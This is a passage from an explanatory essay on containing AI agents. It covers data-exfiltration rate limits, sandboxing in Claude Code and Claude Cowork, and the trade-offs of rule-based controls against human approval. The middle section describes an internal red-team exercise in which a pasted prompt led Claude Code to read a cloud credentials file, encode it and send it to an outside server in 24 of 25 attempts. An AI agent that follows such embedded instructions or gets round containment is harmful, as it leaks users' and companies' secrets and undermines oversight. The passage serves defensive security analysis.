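Suppose a company lets an agent send one megabyte an hour to destinations outside the company. Copying a 20-gigabyte customer database would take 20,000 hours, or about two years and three months. Even if the agent compressed the database to a tenth of its size, the transfer would still take 83 days, which gives the company time to notice. The limit has to apply to the running total across all calls and destinations.

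A 16-character password is 16 bytes. Under a limit of one megabyte an hour, or about 278 bytes a second, the agent could send it out in roughly 0.06 seconds. To make that take a day, the company would have to limit the agent to 16 bytes a day, which is too little for most sentences in an email.

The limit also slows ordinary work, since a three-megabyte photograph would take three hours to send. A company could set a higher limit for destinations it trusts. Passwords and keys are more reliably protected by keeping them where the agent can't read them.

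### Anthropic's containment of Claude

Anthropic's May 2026 account of its own products describes an internal exercise in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with instructions to read a file of cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside server. The agent followed those instructions in 24 of 25 attempts.

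The instruction came from the user, so a model checking for actions the user hadn't requested would have found nothing unusual. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked, by either blocking the connection or denying access to the credentials file. Either limit would have worked even if the contents had been encoded.

This is one reason Anthropic recommends containing the agent first and then using training and classifiers to influence what it does within those limits. Another is that users approve nearly every permission prompt. Claude Code now has a sandbox where the agent can read files and edit those in its workspace but has no network access by default. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that were safe there.

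Claude Cowork's virtual machine can access only the folders the user has shared. These can be read-only, or can allow changes but not deletions. The user's main credentials stay outside the machine, and the agent gets a temporary token with fewer permissions, which Anthropic can cancel separately.

These limits have had problems. Three reported vulnerabilities in Claude Code involved code that ran before the user had agreed to trust a project's folder. The virtual machine also prevented companies' security software from monitoring the agent. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic says this isn't the same as live monitoring. In the upload incident, the well-tested virtual machine worked, but the software Anthropic had written to check destinations failed.

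### Who writes the rules

The main objection to such limits is that they block useful work, as the FIDES and SPA results show. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents may have good reason to follow outside documentation or release selected sensitive information. A company that loses half its agent's usefulness will probably loosen the rules or turn them off.

The limits also require someone to judge which data is confidential, which sites are safe and who may receive what. Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete rules for each tool. Anthropic's allowlist shows that experts can get a rule wrong even when it covers only one destination. A mistake in a rule can let through every action of the same kind, rather than the single action an approver's mistake would allow.

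On the other hand, people can give each of a few rules much more attention than each of thousands of payloads. At the eight seconds per decision in Yan's study, 10,000 approvals would take about 22 hours. If a company spent the same 22 hours on 20 rules, it would have over an hour for each. Several people could review a rule and test it on past actions before the agent starts work, without a task waiting on their answer. They could also correct the rule after an incident.

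The person writing a rule also doesn't need to understand the payload. They can understand a rule that salary data may go only to the payroll company, whether the agent sends a spreadsheet or an encrypted archive. But compliance with the rule doesn't show that the archive contains the right month's salaries, or that the user wanted to send it today. Kolluri and colleagues likewise say that label checks can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not as a check on an agent's own mistakes.
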